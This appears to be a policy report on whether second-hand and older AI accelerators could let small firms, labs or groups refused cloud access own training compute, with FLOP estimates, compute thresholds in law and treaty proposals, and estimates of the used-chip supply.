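# Second-hand GPUs and older AI chips as a way for smaller actors to own training compute

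## Accelerators, owned clusters and what it means for a cloud to refuse a customer

Companies train and run most of today's AI systems on data-center GPUs (graphics processing units). Large operators replace these chips every few years, and the retired ones reach new owners through brokers, auctions and online marketplaces. Developers who want large amounts of computing power normally rent it from a cloud company, which runs the machines in its own data centers, or buy new chips. But a cloud company may turn a customer away, and new chips may cost too much or take too long to arrive. Retired chips might be an alternative in those cases.

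In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a 128-GPU machine entirely from second-hand parts, including the motherboards and network cards, and ran it successfully for a year. They used it to run already trained language models as large as LLaMA-70B, but never to train one.

### From one chip to a cluster

An accelerator is a chip built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. AI computation is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, which an ordinary processor does slowly because it does few calculations at once. GPUs began as chips for computer graphics, which need much the same arithmetic. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, but Google puts most of its chips in its own data centers. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, puts Nvidia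 at about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had sold by late 2025, and at over 66% of the computing capacity in use. A buyer of used accelerators will therefore mostly find Nvidia chips.

A node is one server, usually with eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A cluster is a group of nodes on a shared network, working on one job. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between accelerators, both inside a node and between nodes, and the speeds of these links differ widely. In the cluster that Cao and colleagues built, each of the 16 nodes has eight GPUs in two sets of four. Within a set, the links carry 300 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Between nodes, each network card carries 100 gigabits a second, or 12.5 gigabytes, in each direction, and two GPUs share the card. Data therefore move between nodes at less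 than a tenth of the speed they move within a set.

### Training and inference

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and training is the process that sets them. The parameters start out random or come from an open-weight model, which someone has already trained and put online for anyone to download. On the cluster, the model predicts each next word in a batch of text. Software measures how wrong the predictions were, works backwards to find which small change in each parameter would have made them less wrong, and adjusts all the parameters. A training run repeats this process with one batch after another, and for a large model it can last for months. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and whatever else it needs to carry on, so that a breakdown does not destroy all the work so far.

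Inference means running a model after training. Text goes in, an answer comes out, and the parameters stay as they were.

Old hardware is better suited to inference than to training. Cao and colleagues split the 70-billion-parameter model into as many as 80 slices and put each on its own GPU, which passed its output to the next. This needed only about 3 gigabytes a second between GPUs, well within the old links' capacity. In a large training run, several copies of the model usually learn from different batches at once, and the copies must combine their corrections to the parameters after every step. At two bytes per correction, a 70-billion-parameter model produces 140 gigabytes per copy per step, though engineers spread this traffic over many links and send it while the chips are calculating. Training also takes more memory, because the chips hold the corrections and intermediate results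 as well as the parameters.

Breakdowns also disrupt training more than inference. When a node fails, an inference cluster loses some capacity, which Cao and colleagues covered by keeping 10% more GPUs than they needed. But a training run generally stops until someone removes the failed node and reloads the last checkpoint. Their year of operation is therefore good evidence that second-hand parts can keep working under load, but much weaker evidence that anyone could train a large model on them.

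### The generations on the market at the end of 2026

Nvidia releases a new generation of data-center accelerators roughly every two years. The table lists the main chip of each generation, starting with the V100, and uses Cao and colleagues' release date for the V100.

| Chip | Generation | Launch year | Typical place in the market at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta | 2018 | Widely available second-hand after several waves of retirement |
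| A100 | Ampere | 2020 | On sale second-hand; clouds still rent it out |
| H100 | Hopper | 2022 | A small part of new sales; still in heavy use in clouds, with some units on sale second-hand |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2024 | Recent stock in large data centers; its upgrade, the B300, has overtaken it in new sales |
| Rubin | Rubin | 2026 | The newest; early systems go to large customers |

Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that production of Rubin was building up, and the first production shipments came in the quarter to 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* names OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave among the early users. Hyperscalers, the handful of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud data centers on the largest scale,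 accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that quarter. A small buyer of new chips has to compete with these customers for supply as well as find the money.

An older accelerator here means one at least one generation behind the newest on sale, whether used or unused. By this definition, Rubin's arrival makes even the B200 an older accelerator. In practice, a buyer looking for cheap capacity will consider the V100, the A100 and, with more money, the H100.

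Older AI chips can still be in demand. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the H100 had fallen below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. Yet rents for both the H100 and the A100 rose in the first part of 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA confirms Vera Rubin launch for Q3 as Blackwell demand keeps climbing*. Higher rents give owners less reason to sell these chips.

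Developers also keep training frontier models, the most capable of their day, on a chip for longer than the release schedule suggests. For Nvidia's V100 and the leading designs after it, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* uses a similar figure to argue that developers will probably train frontier models on Hopper chips throughout 2026. By the same measure, the A100's use in frontier training ended around 2024. This reflects the largest developers' move to newer chips and is only weak evidence about whether an A100 can still train a smaller model.

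### Counting arithmetic

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. No chip sustains its advertised peak speed in a real run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak that the run turns into useful work.

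Take a single node of eight A100s. Epoch AI lists the A100 at 624 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which are quick to process but imprecise. Training on the A100 normally uses 16-bit numbers, and as a rule of thumb doubling the precision halves the speed, which gives 312 trillion FLOP/s. Suppose that utilization is 40% and the node runs for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds:

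8 chips × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The 40% figure is an assumption made for this calculation. A badly connected cluster could achieve much less, which would reduce the result proportionally.

To compare clusters made of different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases this conversion on peak 8-bit operations per second. A chip that can perform 512 trillion operations per second counts as 0.26 of an H100. The A100, at 624 trillion, counts as about 0.32, so the node of eight A100s is about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

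This unit is convenient, but it measures only peak speed. Eight A100s have to exchange data that two or three H100s would handle internally, and they need more space and cabling. The unit can be especially misleading for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times. The larger figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. New chips have evidently improved in ways that a count of H100-equivalents misses, so a buyer who relies on that count alone will probably overrate old ones.

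### Preventing a run and interrupting one

A cloud cutoff occurs when a cloud provider refuses, suspends or ends a customer's access to rented compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies should have a role in enforcing AI rules, and describes the options open to a provider. It can refuse a customer outright, or withhold a large amount of compute until the customer shows that it has the right approvals. Once work has begun, the provider can slow it down, cut the number of chips, turn off one workload or close the account.

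A cloud provider can easily close a customer's account because it controls the machines physically and through its management software. Heim and colleagues describe such closures as widespread. More selective action is harder. They judge that providers could probably recognise a large training run from technical data they already collect, but could not identify a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. They wrote with a 2023 US executive order in mind. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so part of their legal context is gone, but providers' control over their own machines never depended on the order.

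A cutoff can do two different things to a developer, and old chips are a much better remedy for one than for the other.

A cutoff before the run begins prevents the run, at least with that provider. The developer has lost no work and still has its data, code and money, so it can try another cloud or buy hardware. Finding, assembling and testing used accelerators takes months, but the developer can plan for that delay. It can still train the model if it gets enough compute elsewhere while the model is still worth training.

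A provider might close a firm's account 40 days into a 60-day training run. If the firm has a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere, it loses perhaps a day of work and needs compute for the last 20 days. If its only checkpoints are in the provider's storage and it can't retrieve them, it may lose all 40 days. Used chips that the firm has yet to buy are little help in the short term. Even a cluster that is ready to use may be slow. At a quarter of the useful speed, the remaining 20 days of training would take 80. The firm may also have to adapt software that its engineers had tuned for different chips.

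The clearest advantage of owned compute, meaning accelerators that belong to the developer using them, is that a training run does not depend on a cloud provider's continuing permission. The developer still needs electricity, and if it keeps its machines in rented space, the landlord can end the lease. But a landlord who supplies floor space and power usually cannot log in to the machines or see what they are computing.

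### Three buyers

How much this matters depends on who is buying. Most buyers fall into one of three types, illustrated below with hypothetical organisations.

The priced-out firm is a small, lawful company that wants to train models but cannot afford new chips or cannot get them in time. A university laboratory is often in the same position. Cao and colleagues describe even a single new node of eight B200s as out of reach for many researchers and organisations. No cloud company has refused this buyer, so it can rent whenever it likes. Used accelerators therefore have to cost less than renting, including electricity, repairs and the staff to run the cluster. If they don't, the firm goes back to the cloud and has lost only some money and time.

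A suspended firm has lost its cloud account, perhaps over a billing dispute or because the provider decided that its work broke the terms of service. It may have done nothing unlawful, and a rival provider may be glad to take it on. But the suspension can interrupt a training run, so getting back to work quickly is likely to matter more to the firm than the price of each chip. A used cluster is worth most to it if the cluster was already running before the dispute.

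The refused group is a customer that cloud providers turn away on safety or legal grounds. A regulator may have denied it a licence, law enforcement may have warned the provider about it, or it may be on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of organisations that face special export restrictions. Other providers are likely to refuse it for the same reasons, so it cannot simply switch. The refusal is meant to prevent a training run altogether, and it would fail if the group could buy enough used accelerators and make them work. Some of the rules that stop a cloud company from serving the group may also forbid sellers from shipping it chips, but a seller who never asks who the buyer is cannot tell the refused group from the priced-out firm.

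## Choosing the training run by which to judge a cluster

At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, a node of eight A100s could train a small research model from scratch in about a month. The same node would need more than 600 years to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Whether a buyer can assemble "meaningful" training capacity therefore depends on which training run is used for comparison, and the candidate runs differ in size by a factor of about ten million.

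### Estimating the size of a run

Analysts usually estimate training compute with one formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so making a prediction takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP.

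Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. N then covers only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a model of this kind from Arcee AI, a small US company. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and its pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on general text) covered 17 trillion tokens:

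6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rule doesn't count all the arithmetic in a training run. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports 2.35 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on 99.8 billion tokens, where the rule gives 2.0 × 10²¹. This error hardly matters here because the runs being compared differ in compute by much more than that.

Two runs with the same FLOP can need very different amounts of chip time. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. Its main pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and 35 days on 1,024. Each chip averaged about 300 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 30% of the H100's peak with 16-bit numbers. Pretraining Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, took 33 days on 2,048 B300s, according to The Decoder. Each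 chip averaged only about 227 trillion useful FLOP per second, although the B300's peak is more than twice the H100's. Early faults on brand-new machines, which Sirovatka and colleagues describe, may explain part of the shortfall. But mixture-of-experts models also move more data for each useful calculation, and used clusters tend to have slow links, so training one on old chips will probably take more chip time than the FLOP figure suggests.

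### From fine-tuning to the frontier

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 13 hours on the A100 node. Companies can do a lot of this work with few chips. Arcee's technology chief told Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, that 64 H100s had been "pretty sufficient" while the company only adapted other developers' models.

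*EngGPT2* (2026) is probably the closest precedent for a buyer of old accelerators who wants to train from scratch. Its developers used about 250,000 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on A100s, for a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. They put the cost at €500,000, or €2 per GPU-hour. The A100s averaged about 65 trillion useful FLOP per second, a fifth of their peak. At that speed, the node above would take twice as long for any training run.

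Small models can still need large training runs if their developers use enough text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which comes to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. *It's All Training* (2026) cites 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024.

Arcee's Trinity Large is a good example of what a small laboratory could do at the start of 2026. Arcee said it spent $20 million over six months on the whole effort, including salaries, data and three other models. This was about half of the venture capital it had raised. *Olmo 3* puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, but that covers only chip time, at $2 an hour.

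DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model of December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4. The usual estimate, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from Epoch AI and is based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI puts it in its least certain class, with a nominal error of a factor of 31 in either direction. The largest published estimates are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Leading laboratories rarely disclose their compute, so newer models may well have used more.

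| Training run | FLOP | Basis | Legal or proposed line crossed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6ND | None |
| Research model with 3.3 billion parameters | 2.35 × 10²¹ | Reported | None |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10²² | Reported | 10²²: monitoring under one proposed treaty |
| Trinity Mini | 1.8 × 10²³ | 6ND | 10²³: EU guide to what counts as general-purpose |
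| Olmo 3 7B | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6ND | None |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | 10²⁴: ban under the same proposed treaty |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6ND | None |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate | 10²⁵: EU presumption of systemic risk |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate | 10²⁶: California and New York |

These figures leave out most of the trial and error. Arcee built Trinity Mini, which has 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, largely to find problems before it started on Trinity Large. This added about 14% to the larger model's compute. Experiments can take a much bigger share. *It's All Training* reports that producing a set of artificially generated training text took 6,145 of the project's 16,044 H100-hours, and exploratory work took the rest. A cluster that could only just complete the final run would be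 too small for a developer who has never done such a run before.

### Lines in law and in proposed treaties

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and take steps to reduce them. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above this threshold. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls anything above that figure "large-scale".

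US states have set higher thresholds. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Both states allow such runs but require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A developer can't avoid any of these thresholds by owning its chips, because they depend on how much compute went into the model, regardless of where the developer got it. But someone training from scratch on used accelerators is unlikely to get near 10²⁶ operations.

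Some proposed treaties would cover much smaller training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training Trinity Large would be illegal under this agreement, and training EngGPT2 would need approval. Governments would also have to locate existing chips, and inspectors would have to monitor any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. That is about 50 A100s, so a seven-node A100 cluster would need monitoring.

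*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this proposal with three others that set FLOP limits. One would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two would require licences from 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷. So the limits in proposals with much the same purpose differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model needs.

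### Why the ladder moves

Developers find better training methods and better data each year, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model, and a given capability takes less compute to reach. Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from about 3x to 60x a year. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute a model needed to predict ordinary text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months. This estimate mostly captures progress in pretraining, and captures little of the improvement in later stages, where models learn to follow instructions or work through hard problems.

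In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI put the results of many tests on a single scale of capability, compared it with training compute, and estimated a faster rate, around 6x. One would expect a higher number, because tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge also reflect gains from later training and better data.

Aaron Scher, one of the people behind the treaty proposal, reached 60x in a rough analysis at the end of 2025. He compared the compute used by the first model to reach a certain test score with the compute later models needed to match it. Later models can be trained on text written by stronger models, and their compute figures leave out what somebody else used to build those stronger models. *It's All Training*, for instance, does not include its calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its GPU-hours. Such comparisons can also overstate the abilities of models whose developers prepared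 them for the tests.

Catching up is the relevant case for a smaller actor, so the 60x figure deserves some weight. But it is the least certain of the three, and it would probably fall if leading developers stopped releasing models or restricted the use of their output. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help more as compute grows, which suggests that small runs have benefited less than large ones. For a buyer of used chips, 3x and 6x seem safer numbers to plan with.

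Suppose a cluster can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3x a year, then in two years the same cluster could train a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods. At 6x a year, the figure is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The owner gets this 9x or 36x gain from other people's research, with the same chips. Some of the new methods may depend on number formats that old chips handle slowly or not at all, so a used cluster might not get the full benefit.

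Frontier developers get the same improvements and also buy more chips. Estimated training compute grew 25 times from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or about fourfold a year. If that continued for two more years, the largest runs would grow another 16 times, from 500 times the compute of a 10²⁴ FLOP run (Grok 4) to 8,000 times. Epoch AI counts Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and projects around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027.

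A firm that wants to sell a competitive model will therefore fall further behind with a fixed cluster, even though each model it trains is better than the last. A policymaker worried about one particular capability, such as help with building a weapon, should pay more attention to the factor of 9 or 36, because that capability gets cheaper every year whether or not the frontier advances.

### Starting from an open-weight model

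A buyer who starts from an open-weight model can avoid most of the compute that pretraining takes. Prime Intellect, a US company that also supplied the clusters for Trinity, built INTELLECT-3 from GLM-4.5-Air, an open base model by the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). It first fine-tuned the model on about 217 billion tokens of worked solutions and conversations, much of it generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, this took 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining a model of that size on as much text as Trinity Large would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 80 times as much.

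Prime Intellect then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, software scores them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. INTELLECT-3 scored higher than Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model on every test that Prime Intellect ran. It scored 88.0% against 82.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 69.3% against 61.5% on a coding test. On a set of difficult science questions, its lead was only about one point. The further training seems to have improved the model's reasoning much more than it added new knowledge.

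The 6ND rule needs an adjustment for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates: 2 to generate the token, 2 to compare the model with a reference copy, and the usual 6 for the update.

Even the adjusted count badly understates the hardware used. In each step of INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems. If every answer had run to the maximum of 65,536 tokens, the step would have required about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each step took the 480 H200s about 1,500 seconds, in which they could have performed 7.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP at peak speed. Utilization was therefore below 5%, leaving aside any answers the software discarded. The whole project, including experiments, occupied 512 H200s for two months, or about 740,000 GPU-hours. That is three times what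 EngGPT2 used from start to finish, although Prime Intellect did no pretraining.

The share of compute spent on these later stages varies widely between projects. For EngGPT2, they took under 2% of the GPU-hours. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, they took nine days on the main cluster, and its developers later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Together, these two periods used about a third as much chip time as pretraining.

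Reinforcement learning may suit a used cluster better than pretraining does. During INTELLECT-3's run, 44 of the 60 nodes did only inference, generating answers without having to coordinate with one another. They needed an updated copy of the model after each step. At two bytes per parameter, a copy is 212 gigabytes. One network card in Cao and colleagues' second-hand cluster, receiving 12.5 gigabytes per second, could take in a copy in about 17 seconds, a short interruption in a 25-minute step. However, Prime Intellect used H200s with much faster links, and older chips would generate the answers more slowly.

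Open-weight models considerably weaken a cloud cutoff, because a group refused cloud access can start with a model whose most expensive stage of training is already complete. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty addresses this with a separate ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

### Three target runs

A target training run needs a deadline as well as a size. Pretraining took 33 days for Trinity Large and about 47 for the larger Olmo 3 model. If a buyer with a small cluster spent two years on either run, a competitor who started when the buyer finished could match the result with a ninth of the compute, even if the compute needed fell only 3x a year.

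Three round figures serve as targets from here on:

- **10²³ FLOP** is a little under twice EngGPT2. It would cover a small general-purpose model from scratch, or more fine-tuning of an open-weight model than INTELLECT-3 received. This is a realistic ambition for a university laboratory or a priced-out firm. The node of eight A100s would need a little over three years.
- **10²⁴ FLOP** is slightly less than Trinity Large or the larger Olmo 3 model. A small laboratory needs about this much to pretrain a model that people will compare with the better open-weight ones. The same node would need 32 years.
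- **10²⁵ FLOP** is three times DeepSeek-V3, half of the usual estimate for GPT-4 and a fiftieth of the one for Grok 4. It is also the line at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The node would need about 320 years, so anyone who wanted to finish within a few months would have to find thousands of used accelerators at roughly the same time.

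## Estimating how many older accelerators come up for sale

Nvidia has sold more than four million H100s and H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory), but nearly all of them are probably still in use in data centers, and the number for sale second-hand is much smaller. Owners retire a fraction of all existing chips each year, and only some of those reach open sale, where anyone with the money can bid. Owners may also move retired chips to another of their own buildings, keep them as spares, scrap them, or sell them privately to firms they already deal with.

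The number of GPUs in use is not the number that will come up for sale. Cao and colleagues conclude that each replacement cycle brings millions of used GPUs to market, because Nvidia shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centers in 2023 and operators replace many such chips about every three years. On that reasoning, the chips of 2023 should be reaching the market in large numbers now. But the main AI chip of 2023 was the H100, which cloud companies still rent out at good prices. The argument works better for the older V100.

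### The stock by generation

The best public count of actual chips is a table of quarterly sales in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, which infers the number of units mainly from companies' revenue and typical prices. Adding up the quarterly estimates for Nvidia gives these totals:

| Chip | Sales period covered | Units sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | February 2022 to end of 2023 | 0.90 million | 0.28 million |
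| A800 (A100 variant for China) | Late 2022 to end of 2023 | 0.12 million | 0.04 million |
| H100 and H200 | Mid-2022 to October 2025 | 4.31 million | 4.31 million |
| H800 (H100 variant for China) | 2023 | 0.12 million | 0.12 million |
| H20 (weaker Hopper chip for China) | 2024 to September 2025 | 1.50 million | 0.22 million |
| B200 and B300 | Late 2024 to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 6.41 million |

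For a single quarter, the 90% range runs from about 25% below the estimate to 30% above it for the A100, and roughly 20% either way for the H100. The A100 total also leaves out about 20 months of sales, because Nvidia launched the chip in May 2020 and the table starts in February 2022. If Nvidia sold A100s in those months at a third of its spring 2022 rate, the total would rise by half a million to about 1.4 million. The table does not include the V100.

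For 2023, the table shows only about 1.3 million chips of the A100 and H100 generations, including the Chinese variants. The 3 million in Cao and colleagues' argument must therefore include many other data-center GPUs, presumably smaller ones of little use for training large models.

These figures also count all chips sold, without subtracting those that have since failed or been retired. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that sales have grown so fast that retirements hardly affect the total, and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Ignoring retirements is reasonable when measuring the world's computing power, but someone who wants to buy retired chips needs to know how many there are. Epoch AI gives Nvidia's chips a likely lifespan of three to six years, but that range is too wide to show how many A100s owners are retiring in 2026.

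Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* data, give a much larger worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of them traced to a known company. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. The total alone doesn't show this, because the sales table also adds up to about 20.7 million individual chips across all makers. But Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China, and the sales table has about 3 million chips of the kinds that went to China, including Huawei's, which come to 1.09 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

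A large part of the 20 million total is Blackwell chips and chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, rather than older GPUs that could be resold. The A100s in the table make up about 1.4% of the total, and the H100s and H200s about 21%.

### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share of Nvidia chips is lower, because Google and Amazon get much of their capacity from chips they design themselves. Epoch AI attributes about half of Nvidia's 2023–2025 revenue from its main AI chips to these five companies.

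The clearest figures by owner are the research firm Omdia's estimates for 2024, which Epoch AI cites. Microsoft bought an estimated 485,000 Hopper GPUs, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Together that is about 1.2 million, or 44% of the roughly 2.7 million that Nvidia sold that year. The other 1.5 million went to smaller cloud companies, AI developers such as xAI, and many other buyers.

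Even these figures are uncertain. Meta announced in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia's estimate. Meta may have changed its plans, or Omdia may have been wrong. Epoch AI is very unsure how much each hyperscaler bought in earlier years, when Nvidia sold nearly all its A100s, so nobody outside these companies can reliably count A100s by owner.

For a buyer, the owners outside the big five may matter more than their share suggests. A hyperscaler can usually find another internal use for an old chip, such as recommending posts and advertisements. A smaller cloud company has fewer such uses and is more likely to run out of money. However, it may have borrowed to buy the chips, and its lenders may not let it sell them.

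### What keeps old chips in service

Owners keep old chips mainly because customers still pay for them. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors in August 2026 about a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. He had said the previous November that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Around the same time, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still in full use. (This was a slight exaggeration, since the chip was five and a half years old.)

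According to PC Gamer, CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee made similar claims in April 2026. He said that CoreWeave's prices for chips of the A100's generation rose during 2025 and that clouds still rent out chips from the late 2010s at a profit. He attributed this mostly to inference.

All of these people benefit if old chips hold their value. CoreWeave's financing depends on its chips' future earnings, and Nvidia's customers will pay more for a chip that lasts. The contract is better evidence than the general remarks about demand because a customer has committed money to it. It shows that someone will pay for A100s for about three more years, but not how many A100s they will pay for. In contrast, Tom's Hardware cites an unnamed Google architect who said in 2024 that a data-center GPU lasts one to three years. If that were typical, almost no A100s would still be running, yet cloud providers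 are renting them out at rising prices.

*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's analysis of these businesses, offers another explanation. Companies rarely remove a rack once it is installed in a hall and connected to power, cooling and the network. The powered hall is harder to get than the chips. When a contract ends, the owner can rent the same machines to another customer, which is better than leaving them switched off as long as the rent exceeds the running cost. Selling the chips means finding a buyer, dismantling the racks and losing income until something replaces them.

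That replacement may not be possible in the same hall. Many older halls are air-cooled, whereas Nvidia's newest rack-sized systems need liquid cooling and much more power per rack. An owner who would have to rebuild the hall first has a good reason to keep running A100s there. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, has reportedly not retired any A100 servers, but it publishes no fleet figures to check this against.

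Loan terms can also stop a sale. Companies such as CoreWeave borrow heavily to buy GPUs, and their lenders usually restrict what they can do with the equipment. Loan agreements normally make an exception for routine disposals, such as selling worn-out machines. But Cape Fear Advisors reports that credit agreements at CoreWeave and two other AI cloud companies, IREN and Nscale, exclude GPU servers from every such exception. To sell the servers, a borrower would presumably have to repay the loan or get the lenders' consent. This is one newsletter's reading of three companies' agreements, so it doesn't show how common these terms are. If other lenders use similar terms, many H100s can't be sold until the debt is repaid or the lenders agree, whatever price a buyer offers.

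### What brings chips onto the market

A shortage of power can also lead owners to replace old chips. Based on the sales table's figures for power and speed, and counting only the power the chips themselves use, one megawatt can run either 2,500 A100s, with the computing speed of about 790 H100s, or about 830 B200s, with the speed of about 2,100 H100s. An owner who can't get more electricity could therefore have 2.7 times the computing speed by replacing A100s with B200s, if the building can take the new machines and Nvidia can deliver them. These owners are probably the most likely source of large, uniform lots of working A100s.

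Cloud companies sometimes close a whole service, which can release many identical machines within a few weeks. Microsoft's Azure, for example, stopped offering V100 machines in September 2025, more than seven years after the chip's release. A closure suggests that the hardware is being retired, but it may never be sold openly, because a cloud company may reuse the parts or send them to a recycler under contract.

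If a cloud company fails, its creditors might sell its hardware to recover their money quickly, which could bring newer chips to market sooner. But in the loans that Cape Fear Advisors examined, the amount a company could borrow depended on the income from its customer contracts. Such lenders would probably look first for another operator to take over the running cluster, because it is worth more installed than dismantled. Buyers who wanted only the chips would get a chance mainly when nobody wanted the site.

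Cancelled orders are a less promising source. Epoch AI notes that large customers cancelled or delayed some orders for Blackwell systems after overheating problems. When Nvidia has more orders than chips, it can send the cancelled units to the next customer. They reach resellers only if a distributor or server maker already holds stock that nobody else has ordered, and those chips are new and sell for close to full price.

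### Retired public supercomputers

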